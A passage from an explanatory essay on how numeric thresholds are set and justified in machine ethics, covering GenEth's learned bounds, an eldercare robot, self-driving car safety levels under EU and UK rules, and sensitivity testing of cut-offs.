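The proof depends on the scores as well as the verdicts. Accepting a refusal scores 1 for autonomy if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and 2 if it is. The decision in case A is fully autonomous because it rests on settled beliefs and not on ignorance, pressure or illness. But the verdicts do not fix the higher score at 2. If it were 6, weights of 11, 6 and 10 would reproduce the learned principle in all 18 cases the system can represent. The principle is to try again only if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large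 benefit. In case A, these weights give 70 points for autonomy and 68 for the other two duties combined.

So the proof rules out weights only for one particular set of scores. A weighted sum with a better scale could have matched the verdicts, and the designers, who chose the scale, could have changed it. The bounds still have an advantage, because one of the learned sets, "autonomy ≥ 3", decides the case however much harm is at stake. The weighted sum would no longer match this rule if the harm scale had another grade.

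One objection in Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) overlooks this difference. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager sent to prison to please its shareholders. If 10,000 people benefit, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, but if only one shareholder benefits, −2 would be enough. This is a good objection to a weighted sum, but with a bound like "autonomy ≥ 3", the number of shareholders makes no difference. Their complaint that the approach has no adequate account of what autonomy is is stronger, because a bound doesn't help if the designers score the violation wrongly.

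*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later medical adviser that uses cases to learn the connection strengths in a network, rather than bounds or a plain weighted sum. A node for autonomy, for example, can pass its value to a node for following the patient's preference, and the nodes keep updating until their values settle. The program starts from random connection strengths and repeatedly improves on the ones that perform best. Such a network can represent duties that interact, but it has no single bound to cite as an explanation.

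### A robot that ranks its actions

The same method later controlled a robot that assists an elderly person. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents virtual and physical versions of the robot, and *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) explains in detail how it works. The robot has six actions: charging its battery, reminding the person about medication, engaging someone who has been still for too long, warning that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and returning to a position where it waits for tasks. It has seven duties and a principle with ten sets of bounds.

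The robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low. A decision tree, a branching series of questions about these facts, then gives every action a score for each duty. The tree was learned from examples that the project's ethicist provided. The robot then uses the principle to rank the actions and performs the top one.

Suppose the robot's battery is full, it is time for medication, and the person has refused after a reminder from the robot. These are the scores of the three highest-ranked actions on the duties where they differ.

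| Action | Staying ready | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for tasks | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Warning beats notifying because it is equally good at preventing harm and intrudes less. It beats waiting under a set of bounds that requires an action to be at least 1 point better at preventing harm and at most 2 points worse at doing good. Warning is exactly 2 points worse at doing good, so it only just passes. If the program had learned a bound of −1 for doing good, neither warning nor waiting would beat the other.

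Sorting also requires consistent comparisons, which learned bounds don't guarantee. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as defining a transitive relation, so if one action passes against a second and the second passes against a third, the first should also pass against the third. One of the robot's sets of bounds lets an action be up to 1 point worse at staying ready if it is no worse at anything else. Suppose three actions score 0, 1 and 2 for readiness and are otherwise identical. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first. A sorting program that compares only neighbors could leave them in that order and choose the first, which is the worst. Luce's small differences cause the same problem, and here the tolerance for them comes from bounds that the program left at −1.

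When two actions each pass against the other, Liao and colleagues conclude that there is no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. That is reasonable if the ethicists considered the conflict and found it evenly balanced, but nobody had considered it in the case of the pedestrian and the lane.

### Relying on agreement

GenEth learns only from cases where ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson expect enough of these because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. The Andersons think a machine should not decide at all where ethicists really disagree. They add that the program can at least show whether the ethicists differ about which duties matter, how far each action satisfies them, or how the duties compare.

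Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have no way to abstain, since doing nothing is also a choice. The car in case 6 either takes the wheel or doesn't. They also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are reliable, and cite evidence that irrelevant features of a situation can sway people's moral judgments. Their evidence about ethicists is weaker because, as they acknowledge, it concerns whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. They would derive rules from consistency instead. A reason for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reason acts the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test because, if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. This approach avoids polling ethicists, but someone still has to describe the reasons for each action correctly.

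Even if ethicists have the authority to set levels for other people, which is a separate question, they would have to agree on how to score actions as well as on verdicts. In the test, the most contested questions were about patients who refuse treatment, the same type of decision that supplied the proof against weights. Ethicists who agree on every verdict can still produce different thresholds if they score the actions differently. If one of them gave reckless speeding the same scores as mild speeding, the six driving verdicts would still be consistent, but no principle based on those scores could stop the reckless driver without also stopping the mild one. If an ethicist later wanted that distinction, GenEth would detect a contradiction and prompt the ethicist to widen the range of scores or add a duty. Because GenEth can accommodate almost any set of verdicts this way, finding a principle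 that fits them all is no evidence that the verdicts are right.

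## Deciding who fixes the level and on what grounds

Even if ethicists agreed on every verdict, their agreement alone would not entitle them to set levels for everyone else. Developers, users, regulators and the people a machine puts at risk also have some claim to set them. Self-driving cars are a good case for comparing these claims because the cars endanger people who never agreed to ride in them, and lawmakers have already tried to define how safe the cars must be.

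### Developers

In machine ethics research, developers usually set the thresholds themselves. Singh and colleagues say they chose the moral parameters of their game-playing agents by hand. They tried several tolerances, from zero to four violations per game. For the agents with some tolerance, they set the penalty for each permitted violation at 1 point, below the roughly 2.5 points that killing an animal earned. They did this so that the agents would commit the violations they were allowed, which is a good reason in an experiment about tolerances but not a moral reason.

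Alcaraz remarks that a threshold's value may be somewhat arbitrary, and he leaves experts to set the tolerance of his own agents. In one of his simulated towns, a taxi could take a forbidden shortcut across the pavement. It obeyed the rule when its tolerance was zero, but with a tolerance of one violation it took the shortcut and earned a higher reward. The program that judged violations modelled two stakeholders, the taxi company and law enforcement, but not the people on the pavement.

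Developers should have a say in setting the level because they know best what a measure captures and what levels a system can reach. But a lenient level lets them sell sooner, and choosing a number can look like routine tuning even when it changes a machine's duties. Dargasz calls such a number an "ethical hyper-parameter". Hyper-parameters are settings that engineers choose before training a model, such as how fast it learns.

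In her bridge world, the duty to rescue a swimmer conflicts with the duty not to push anyone only if the rescue must be as fast as possible. If a slightly slower rescue is good enough, the agent can wait for the bridge to clear and fulfill both duties.

Dargasz argues that programmers should not set this number, because choosing it is a moral decision as well as a technical one. She proposes that a moral judge, such as a group of the system's stakeholders, teach it to the agent through feedback. The judge must also be free to set no threshold, since someone who believes in a duty to rescue people as fast as possible would not accept a slower rescue as good enough.

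Dargasz also worries about misleading explanations. An agent that stands still while reporting that it is fulfilling its duty to rescue will confuse anyone who doesn't know the threshold. One of her solutions is to write the threshold into the agent's reasons. Not pushing takes priority if some safe first step still leaves the expected result of the rescue above the threshold, and otherwise rescue does. People can then see the number and dispute it. She leaves open how feedback on cases would produce a number, and GenEth's bounds suggest that this will be difficult, because many numbers can fit the same verdicts. Programmers would also keep some influence, since they decide how to score a rescue.

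### Ethicists and users

Ethicists can spot a rule that treats similar cases differently, and they can give reasons for a level where other people might only report a feeling. Like expert committees in general, they have more trouble committing to one side of a trade-off. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) discusses a committee that Germany formed in 2016 to draft guidelines for automated vehicles. The committee firmly prohibited distinctions by age or gender, which few people would dispute, but it was inconclusive on harder questions. One rule prohibits offsetting victims against one another, then adds that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. According to a later explanation of the rules, software can't always save the driver, but it can't put the driver's well-being last either.

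The committee's guidance is too vague for any engineer to get a number from it. Awad and colleagues find the vagueness understandable, because whatever the committee chose, some members would have had to support a decision they disagreed with.

Users have a strong claim to set the level where they bear most of the consequences. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a care robot with an adjustable character. In the test case, a resident acknowledges a medication reminder but doesn't take the medication. The robot's rules require it to report this to a care worker, but it can also remind the resident again or just record the missed dose. Three settings control when it may break a rule: the weight it gives to the resident's autonomy, the weight it gives to the resident's well-being, and the risk it accepts. Raising the autonomy setting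 lowers the autonomy score an action needs before the robot will break a rule to take it. The robot also checks the action against the recorded opinions of an experienced care practitioner.

Ramanayake and Nallur argue that no single robot behavior suits every care home, and that imposing a majority's values on a group with a different culture can be wrong. This is a good argument against setting one level for all residents, but it doesn't settle who should adjust the robot, since the resident, the family and the manager of the home may want different settings. The argument also applies badly to cars, because a driver who accepts more risk to arrive sooner imposes that risk on pedestrians too.

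### The people at risk

Pedestrians and cyclists perhaps have the strongest claim to a say in the level of risk, because they face the danger without the benefit of the ride. But they could demand zero risk, which no car can achieve, so it would be unreasonable to let them set the level alone. A more modest demand is that a new technology should not leave them worse off.

An overall safety figure doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that in a billion hours of driving, human drivers kill 60 people in vehicles and 40 pedestrians. Self-driving cars that killed 20 people in vehicles and 60 pedestrians over the same hours would reduce total deaths from 100 to 80 but increase pedestrian deaths by 50%. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. It mainly meant differences among drivers, whose performance varies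 with experience, impairment and conditions, but the warning applies equally to differences among victims.

Engineers also have to decide whose risk to calculate. Planning software often treats risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user. The same risk limit may rule out different maneuvers depending on whether it applies to the car or to a cyclist beside it. The people at risk therefore need a say in whose risk is measured, as well as in where the limit is set.

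### The public and regulators

The public includes everyone at risk, and a level most people have accepted has a legitimacy that a company's choice lacks. Awad and colleagues list three objections to letting the public decide: irrelevant factors can influence people's answers, a majority can put its own interests above a minority's, and many people may not know enough to form a sensible opinion. In response, they cite the philosopher John Dewey, who thought the public could contribute well if it received clear, accessible information.

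They propose showing people short descriptions of cases where values conflict and learning bounds from their answers, much as GenEth does with ethicists. They tried this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Such answers may show whom people would protect first, but not how often they would accept an accident. The method also records only one preferred action for each case, so if that action is the majority's choice, a 51–49 split is recorded the same way as unanimity.

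Regulators can hear all these parties, hold every manufacturer to the same level and answer to elected politicians. But they depend on manufacturers for much of their information, and a new government can reverse their decisions, as the American dispute over the four-fifths rule shows. They can also decline to choose a number, as the European Union has largely done on the most important question about self-driving cars.

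It seems best to divide the work. Developers can report which levels are achievable and what each would require, and ethicists can test proposed levels for consistency. For risks that fall on other people, a public authority should make the final choice after hearing from those who bear the risk. Users can adjust the levels that mainly affect themselves.

### Numbers from law and technical codes

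Whoever chooses the number has to justify it, and existing law is the easiest place to look for grounds. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, includes some exact levels. When such a vehicle turns across oncoming traffic, drivers with priority should not normally have to slow down. If dense traffic makes that impractical, the vehicle must still leave them a minimum time, calculated from their speed, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at no more than 3 meters per second squared. With that reaction time and braking, a driver approaching at 50 kilometers per hour needs about 53 meters to stop, a distance the car would cover in 3.8 seconds without braking.

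This is a good use of a technical code. The number reflects a judgment about how much one road user may demand of another, and manufacturers, officials and courts can all check it. Developers don't have to decide for themselves how close is too close.

The regulation is much less definite about how safe the whole vehicle must be, and it leaves the manufacturer to propose an acceptable level of risk. The vehicle must be free of "unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services. The manufacturer must define the criteria for judging this, taking into account available data on accidents, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the current state of technology.

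Regulators can be stricter where the task is easier. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves. These cars may go no faster than 30 kilometers per hour and must avoid all collisions with people or objects in their path. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the criteria for passing the tests. The regulation also removed the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for this use, but kept it for other fully automated vehicles under the same scheme.

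A standard borrowed from law can fit poorly because lawmakers may have written it for another purpose. Britain's "careful and competent" standard for self-driving cars comes from the law on human drivers. A court can apply it after an incident by asking what a good driver would have done, but officials approving a self-driving car have to apply it beforehand, to millions of situations that nobody has listed.

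### Numbers from moral obligation

Sometimes an obligation itself determines the threshold. Dargasz considers what would make a rescue good enough, and one natural answer is that the agent must reach the swimmer before the swimmer drowns. She points out that this is a different duty from rescuing people as fast as possible. If people can stay afloat for four minutes, that fact sets the limit at four minutes, and nobody has to choose a number.

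If the agent doesn't know how long this swimmer can last, it needs a limit on the probability of arriving too late. The duty to arrive in time doesn't determine whether that limit should be 1% or 5%.

Obligations can also support different levels for different harms. Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, although others deny that the distinction matters. On the first view, the agent should accept a smaller risk of pushing someone into the water than of failing to save someone who fell in. The same view would support a stricter limit on crashes a car causes than on crashes it fails to prevent, but it doesn't determine how much stricter the limit should be.

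The Regulation on automated vehicles includes two obligations of this kind. If a car can't avoid endangering someone's life, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics, and it may not put protecting people inside it ahead of protecting people outside. Both obligations rule out some ways of distributing risk, such as accepting a greater danger to a cyclist to spare the passenger a smaller one, but neither limits the total risk the car may create.

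### Numbers from deliberation

Where obligations allow a range of levels, people can discuss cases and try to agree on one. Ziegfeld and colleagues tested this for their lung app with a pharmacist, a pediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also had the disease. The group used a game board and five-point scales for factors such as pain and lifestyle. They placed poker chips on each level of a scale to mark the advice they would accept there: green for care at home, yellow for medication and red for contacting a professional that day. They then discussed how the factors interacted.

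Besides setting levels, the group replaced pain with shortness of breath, which its members considered more relevant to the disease. They agreed that if any one factor led to advice to contact a professional, that advice should override milder advice based on the others. They also refused to let staff shortages limit a patient's care, even though pressure on healthcare was one of the values the researchers had brought to the workshop.

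This is an advantage over a survey, in which people can only answer the questions they are asked. But three people from the researchers' own networks can't represent all patients. The "safe side" they preferred also disadvantages people who didn't take part, such as patients who wait longer for an appointment. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the results as an illustration of the method, and a health service would need a larger and more varied group before relying on them.

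The British government has also used deliberation to help prepare its safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explores what members of the public expect of self-driving cars.

Surveys reach more people and can produce a number. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They asked some people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving cars, and asked others about human drivers. By comparing the answers, they estimated that people would tolerate the two equally if self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. About half of the respondents wanted a risk one hundredth of the existing one.

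Such answers are evidence of what people will tolerate, but following them could lead to avoidable deaths. If a car five times as safe as a human driver is ready now, keeping it off the road until it is a hundred times as safe means more people die in the meantime. Some people who asked for the hundredfold improvement might change their minds if they saw this calculation, which is a reason to combine surveys with discussion.

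### How safe a self-driving car must be

The levels proposed for self-driving cars differ in size and in what they apply to.

Geisslinger and colleagues, in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), apply a risk limit to single maneuvers. Their software chooses among trajectories, the paths the car could take over the next few seconds, using five principles: reducing overall risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, taking responsibility into account and keeping within a maximum acceptable risk. Only the maximum is a threshold, while the other principles guide how the planner distributes risk among road users.

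Comparing a limit on each trajectory with a limit on each hour requires knowing how often the car comes close to the trajectory limit. Suppose a car follows a new five-second trajectory 720 times an hour, and each trajectory may carry at most a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. If every trajectory were right at the limit, the car would cause 7.2 deaths in 10 million hours on average. If only one trajectory in a hundred were at the limit and the rest carried almost no risk, it would cause about 0.072 deaths under the same limit.

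In a footnote to Regulation 2022/1426, the EU suggests that a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, "could be considered" when automated vehicles first enter the market. At an average speed of 40 kilometers per hour, that is one death in 400 million kilometers. The amendment of March 2026 left the footnote unchanged. The figure is only an example, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

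In its voluntary guidance, the JRC, the European Commission's research service, explains that the figure comes from aggregate accident data. It reflects the whole mix of traffic, including drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so it doesn't show how careful and competent drivers perform, which manufacturers are to consider under the regulation where data exist. The JRC also allows manufacturers to consider that society tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than ordinary crashes, and suggests raising the standard over time.

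Even this lenient figure is hard to verify on the road. A fleet must drive for about 30 million hours without causing a death before its makers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10⁻⁷. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would take about five and a half years. Manufacturers therefore must rely partly on simulation, and the JRC warns that the results are valid only if the simulated situations and sensor failures are realistic.

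The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims for Britain's safety principles, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain must be safer with them than without them. This standard has no numerical threshold, but the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) describes it as higher than the standard of the average human driver.

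It is possible to meet one of the two aims without meeting the other. Suppose self-driving cars cause half as many deaths per hour as careful drivers, but are so convenient that people spend three times as long in cars. Total deaths could then rise even though each hour of travel is safer.

The general standard is law, but the ten principles that officials will use to apply it are still only proposals from the government. They cover behavior such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The consultation on them closed on September 9, 2026. According to BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers, the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027.

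To compare the levels, suppose that the EU's figure is the average for human drivers, and that careful and competent drivers cause half as many deaths as average. The second assumption is invented, because the British standard doesn't specify a rate. The last column applies each level to a million cars, each operating ten hours a day.

| Level | Standing in late 2026 | Deaths per hour | Deaths per year |
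| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU's indicative rate | Example in a regulation in force | 10⁻⁷ | 365 |
| Careful and competent driver | Standard in British law, principles in draft | 5 × 10⁻⁸ (assumed) | about 183 |
| Four to five times as safe as human drivers | Survey result | 2 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 73 to 91 |
| A hundred times as safe | Wish of about half of those surveyed | 10⁻⁹ | about 4 |

The survey participants weren't judging European traffic, so these conversions show only the rough size of the gap. Even so, some people would approve a fleet that others would reject as a hundred times too dangerous, and better engineering data would not settle the disagreement.

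### Is any exact line arbitrary?

In 2000, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander raised a general objection to exact lines. He was criticizing threshold deontology, the view that acts such as torturing an innocent person are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but become permissible once enough lives are at stake. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, it is hard to explain why it isn't 900 or 2,000, and how a single life can make the difference between a terrible wrong and a permissible act.

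Alexander also pointed out a perverse consequence. If the threshold is 1,000 people and 999 are in danger, someone could make the torture permissible by putting one more person in danger. The torture would then save all 1,000.

Safety rates can be manipulated in a similar way. Suppose a company's cars cause two deaths in 10 million hours of city driving, twice the EU's indicative rate. If the cars then spent another 10 million hours circling empty parking lots without killing anyone, their overall rate would fall to the indicative rate, but city driving would be no safer. The EU regulation partly guards against this by requiring comparisons with similar services and situations, but someone has to decide which situations are similar.

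The usual reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that a boundary can be vague and still be real. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not, but some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, a car that killed someone every thousand hours would clearly be unacceptable, and one that killed someone every trillion hours would clearly be safe enough, even if it's unclear which rates in between are acceptable.

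Vagueness is a practical problem, though, because engineers need a target and officials have to treat competing companies alike. A convention can solve it by picking one number from a justified range. Most countries set the voting age at 18, although judgment develops gradually. Seventeen or 19 would also have been reasonable, but 5 or 50 would not.

This is a good defense of a safety level for cars, but it is less convincing for torture. If an act is gravely wrong, it seems strange that a convention could make it permissible. A traffic rule doesn't have that problem, because part of its purpose is to give people something definite to rely on.

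The reply also works best when the range is narrow. Choosing 18 over 19 affects a small group for one year, but in the table, the two ends of the range differ by about 360 deaths a year. Even if the final number is a convention, whoever sets it should publish the range they considered reasonable, their reasons for choosing a point within it, and a date for reviewing it.

A convention doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the figures either. Regulators can reduce it by defining in advance what counts as an hour of operation, and by setting separate levels for city streets and motorways so that safe hours on one type of road can't offset dangerous hours on the other.

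### Who judges that a level has been reached

A company that sets its own threshold may also decide when it has met it. The AI developer Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, criticized the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said publishing it could speed up other developers.

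Under EU vehicle approval rules, a manufacturer may retain its confidential safety analysis but must let the approval authority inspect it, and the vehicle can't go on sale without that authority's approval. METR, by contrast, could examine Anthropic's evidence and publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still decided whether it had met its threshold.

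## Testing how far the decision depends on the level

People who had no say in setting a threshold can still find out how much the decision depends on it. In the home monitoring example, the system picks the triggered camera whether the safety threshold is 80% or 90%, so the choice between those levels makes no difference to the man, though the choice between 90% and 92% would. To check this, they need the list of options, each option's score on each measure, and the rule for choosing among them, including how it breaks ties.

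### Finding the flip points

With a fixed list of options, an option starts or stops passing only when a threshold crosses its score. Anyone can therefore find the flip points by hand:

1. Pick one threshold and leave the others where they are.
2. Set it at each option's score in turn, and then at a level that no option reaches, if there is one.
3. Apply the whole rule each time and write down the chosen option.
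4. Return to the original level and repeat the process for the next threshold.

With the safety threshold at 90%, the limit on video has a single flip point, at 20 minutes. Below that, no option passes. At any limit from 20 minutes up, even 600, the system picks the triggered camera because ties go to the option with the least video. If ties went to the option that notices the most falls, there would be flip points at 20, 50 and 480 minutes, and the system would pick the timed camera at a limit of 60 minutes. The tie-break therefore needs testing too.

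A machine that learns its behavior has no such list, so someone has to plan or train again at each level, which is slow. Singh and colleagues needed about three hours on a high-end graphics processor for each of their 183 training runs. A faster approach is to start with a few widely spaced levels and add more only where the behavior differs, though this can miss a change that reverses between two tested levels.

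### Changing two levels together

The system chooses the all-night camera only when both the safety threshold and the video limit are raised, so testing one level at a time misses it. With only the safety threshold raised, the all-night camera still records too much video, and with only the video limit raised, the triggered camera still wins the tie-break. The table shows the system's choice for every combination of levels.

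| Safety threshold | Video limit under 20 minutes | 20 to under 50 | 50 to under 480 | 480 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 72% | Sensors | Sensors | Sensors | Sensors |
| Above 72%, up to 91% | None | Triggered | Triggered | Triggered |
| Above 91%, up to 94% | None | None | Timed | Timed |
| Above 94%, up to 99% | None | None | None | All-night |
| Above 99% | None | None | None | None |

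Smaller changes interact too. Lowering the video limit alone from 60 to 40 minutes doesn't change the choice of the triggered camera, while raising the safety threshold alone from 90% to 92% changes the choice to the timed camera. If the designers make both changes, no option passes.

Suppose the designers consider any safety threshold from 88% to 94% reasonable, and any video limit from 30 to 60 minutes. If they vary either level alone, some option always passes. But if they vary both, no option passes in a third of the combinations, while half lead to the triggered camera and a sixth to the timed one. These shares are probabilities only if every combination is equally plausible.

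The range of levels to test should come from the people affected. With the man's ten-minute limit on video and a 90% safety threshold, no option meets both levels. If the safety threshold is his daughter's 99% and video is unlimited, the system films all night. The triggered camera remains the choice when the levels change slightly, but not when they change by as much as this family disagrees.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of values. Four options and five values can require 3,125 tests, which a computer can run in moments. Noticing every threshold in the design is harder. Dargasz points out that a network trained to identify safe actions adds its own moral threshold. An agent that also has a level for a good-enough rescue therefore has at least two thresholds to vary.

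### When nothing passes

Designers can mark the infeasible combinations in advance and decide whether, in those cases, the system should do nothing, relax a level or ask a person.

Doing nothing needs a score like any other option. Switching the monitoring system off protects the man's privacy completely, but his falls then go undetected, which is worse than using the sensors alone. Doing nothing suits machines that have a safe way to stop, as a car often does in a parking lot but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

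Designers who relax a level have to choose which one. With a safety threshold of 92% and a video limit of 40 minutes, lowering the threshold by one percentage point makes the triggered camera acceptable, while adding ten minutes to the limit makes the timed camera acceptable. Neither change is obviously smaller, because the two values have no common scale. It is better to decide beforehand which level to relax, and by how much, as Bartleby-1.2's operator does. Otherwise the outcome may depend on a fallback in the software, as when the thresholded lexicographic rule maximizes a value whose threshold can't be reached and ignores the rest.

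Asking a person works if someone is available and there is time. The monitoring system could ask the man at dinner, but a car about to crash has no time to ask anyone. Kolker and colleagues treat a case as a moral dilemma whenever even the best policy has a non-acceptability above zero, and a designer could use the same test to decide when the machine should ask. When the system does ask, it should list the settings that come closest to acceptable and how far each falls short, because the man can't choose if he is told only that no setting is acceptable.

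### What a slightly looser limit is worth

Even when something passes, designers may want to know how much the task would gain from a looser limit. Take a planner with a tolerance, like the one for the simulated car. Write r(π) for the expected total reward of policy π, c(π) for its expected total penalty, and V(τ) for the best reward available at tolerance τ:

V(τ) = max r(π) subject to c(π) ≤ τ.

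Suppose the best policy at τ uses up the whole tolerance. A standard theorem about linear programs guarantees a weight λ, zero or more, at which this policy also has the highest r(π) − λc(π) of all policies. Every policy π therefore satisfies

r(π) − λc(π) ≤ V(τ) − λτ.

A policy that meets some other tolerance τ′ has c(π) ≤ τ′, so

V(τ′) ≤ V(τ) + λ(τ′ − τ).

Raising the tolerance by one unit gains at most λ, and lowering it by one unit loses at least λ. Where a small increase gains as much per unit as a small decrease loses, both rates equal λ, which is called the shadow price.

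For example, suppose a car has two roads to drive. Speeding on the main road saves 40 seconds and incurs a penalty of 10, while speeding on the side road saves 15 seconds and incurs a penalty of 5. Speeding on the main road saves more time per unit of penalty, so the planner uses its tolerance there first. The shadow price is 4 seconds per unit up to a tolerance of 10, 3 seconds per unit from 10 to 15, and zero above 15.

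The shadow price can't rise as the tolerance grows, because the planner may choose between policies at random. Suppose it tosses a coin between the best policy for a tolerance of 3 and the best policy for 9. The expected penalty is at most 6, and the expected reward is halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for 6 must do at least as well, so raising the tolerance from 3 to 6 adds at least as much expected reward as raising it from 6 to 9.

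When the options are fixed, the result changes in jumps instead. If the monitoring system detects as many falls as it can within a limit on video, the share it detects rises from 72% to 91% when the limit reaches 20 minutes, to 94% at 50 and to 99% at 480. Between these jumps the shadow price is zero. At a limit of 60 minutes, this correctly reflects that one more minute would add nothing, but it doesn't show that 420 more would raise the share to 99%. The gains can also grow as the limit rises. If the fifth setting described earlier (92% and 45 minutes) were included, raising the limit from 20 to 45 minutes would add one percentage point, and the next five minutes would add two.

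A reader can estimate the simulated car's shadow price from Svegliato and colleagues' published prices of morality by dividing each drop in price by the three-unit increase in tolerance that produced it. The table gives the results in percentage points per unit of tolerance. In the first row, the figure for zero tolerance again comes from the car with the longer list of forbidden states.

| Tolerance | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
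| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.21 |
| 3 to 6 | 1.37 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| 6 to 9 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 0.83 |

These averages could hide a sharp change inside an interval. The coin-toss argument also doesn't strictly guarantee that the figures fall, because the price of morality is the largest gap over all states, and the state with the largest gap may differ between tolerances. The figures do fall on every trip, but on the first two they barely change after a tolerance of 3. They don't show a natural place to stop at 6 or 9. Someone who defends 9 has to justify accepting another unit of expected penalty for about 1.35 points.

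Thresholds on probabilities also imply exchange rates. Suppose an alarm calls a nurse whenever it estimates at least a 5% chance of a fall. If that level minimizes expected harm, a missed fall is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1. A family might accept the 5% threshold without much thought but object to that ratio. *Ethics2vec* simulates 20 agents with different ratios of this kind and recovers the ratios from the agents' inputs, their actions and the correct actions.

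### Scores close to the threshold

So far the scores have been exact, but real scores have errors. Suppose an option scores 0.82 against a floor of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.03. The score is two-thirds of a standard error above the floor. If errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known about the option, there is about a 25% chance that its true score is below the floor.

If the score is a share of cases, a standard error of 0.03 corresponds to about 164 cases. To bring the chance down to 5% at the same score, the designers would need about 1,000. They could instead keep the small sample and require a measured score of at least 0.85, but this would reject some options that are actually good enough. How strict the requirement should be depends on whether it is worse to accept an option that falls short or to reject one that is good enough.

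The risk of error grows with the number of values. If an option has to meet five floors and has an independent 25% chance of truly missing each, the chance that it meets them all is only 24%. Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a product against a floor of 0.80, and each has a true score of 0.78 and a 25% chance of measuring 0.80 or more. The chance that at least one passes is about 95%, so the company should test the winner again on new cases before relying on the result.

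A larger sample doesn't correct a bad measure. Pandit and colleagues used two cost models to screen the same 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot. Their own model approved 786, and Safe RLHF's approved 94. Human experts agreed with about 91% of each model's approvals, so checking only the approved answers would have made the two models look equally good. Here the choice of model could matter far more than any reasonable change in the limit, so the test should vary the model as well as the levels.

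### How poverty researchers test their cut-offs

Poverty researchers have worked on this problem for years, because their results also depend on chosen thresholds. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and researchers at Oxford publish a global poverty index based on a method by Sabina Alkire and James Foster. The index has ten indicators, each with its own cut-off. For instance, a household is deprived in schooling if no member aged ten or older has completed six years. A household's members count as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least one-third. UNDP's *Technical Note* (2025) keeps this level.

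Schooling has a weight of 1/6, and electricity, housing and cooking fuel have 1/18 each. A household deprived in all four has a total of exactly one-third and counts as poor. If it gets electricity, its total falls to 5/18 and it no longer counts as poor.

The researchers then vary the cut-off and check which comparisons hold. In the strictest version of the test, a region counts as less poor than another only if its share of poor people is no larger at any cut-off and smaller at some. Many comparisons fail this test, so *Robustness Analysis and Statistical Inference*, a textbook chapter on the method, also describes a version restricted to cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.4. A milder check is to calculate the share of pairwise comparisons that keep their order. In *Revising the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2022) compared 105 countries and found that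 95% of the pairwise orderings held across a plausible range of cut-offs, and almost 90% across plausible weights.

Alkire and Nogales Carvajal (2019), in *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, tried 10 cut-offs and 231 sets of weights on regions within countries. For cut-offs between 20% and 50%, more than 70% of regional comparisons stayed the same in most countries. They note that most earlier studies changed one setting at a time, and propose changing the cut-off together with the indicators or the weights. They add that the more the results depend on a setting, the stronger its justification has to be.

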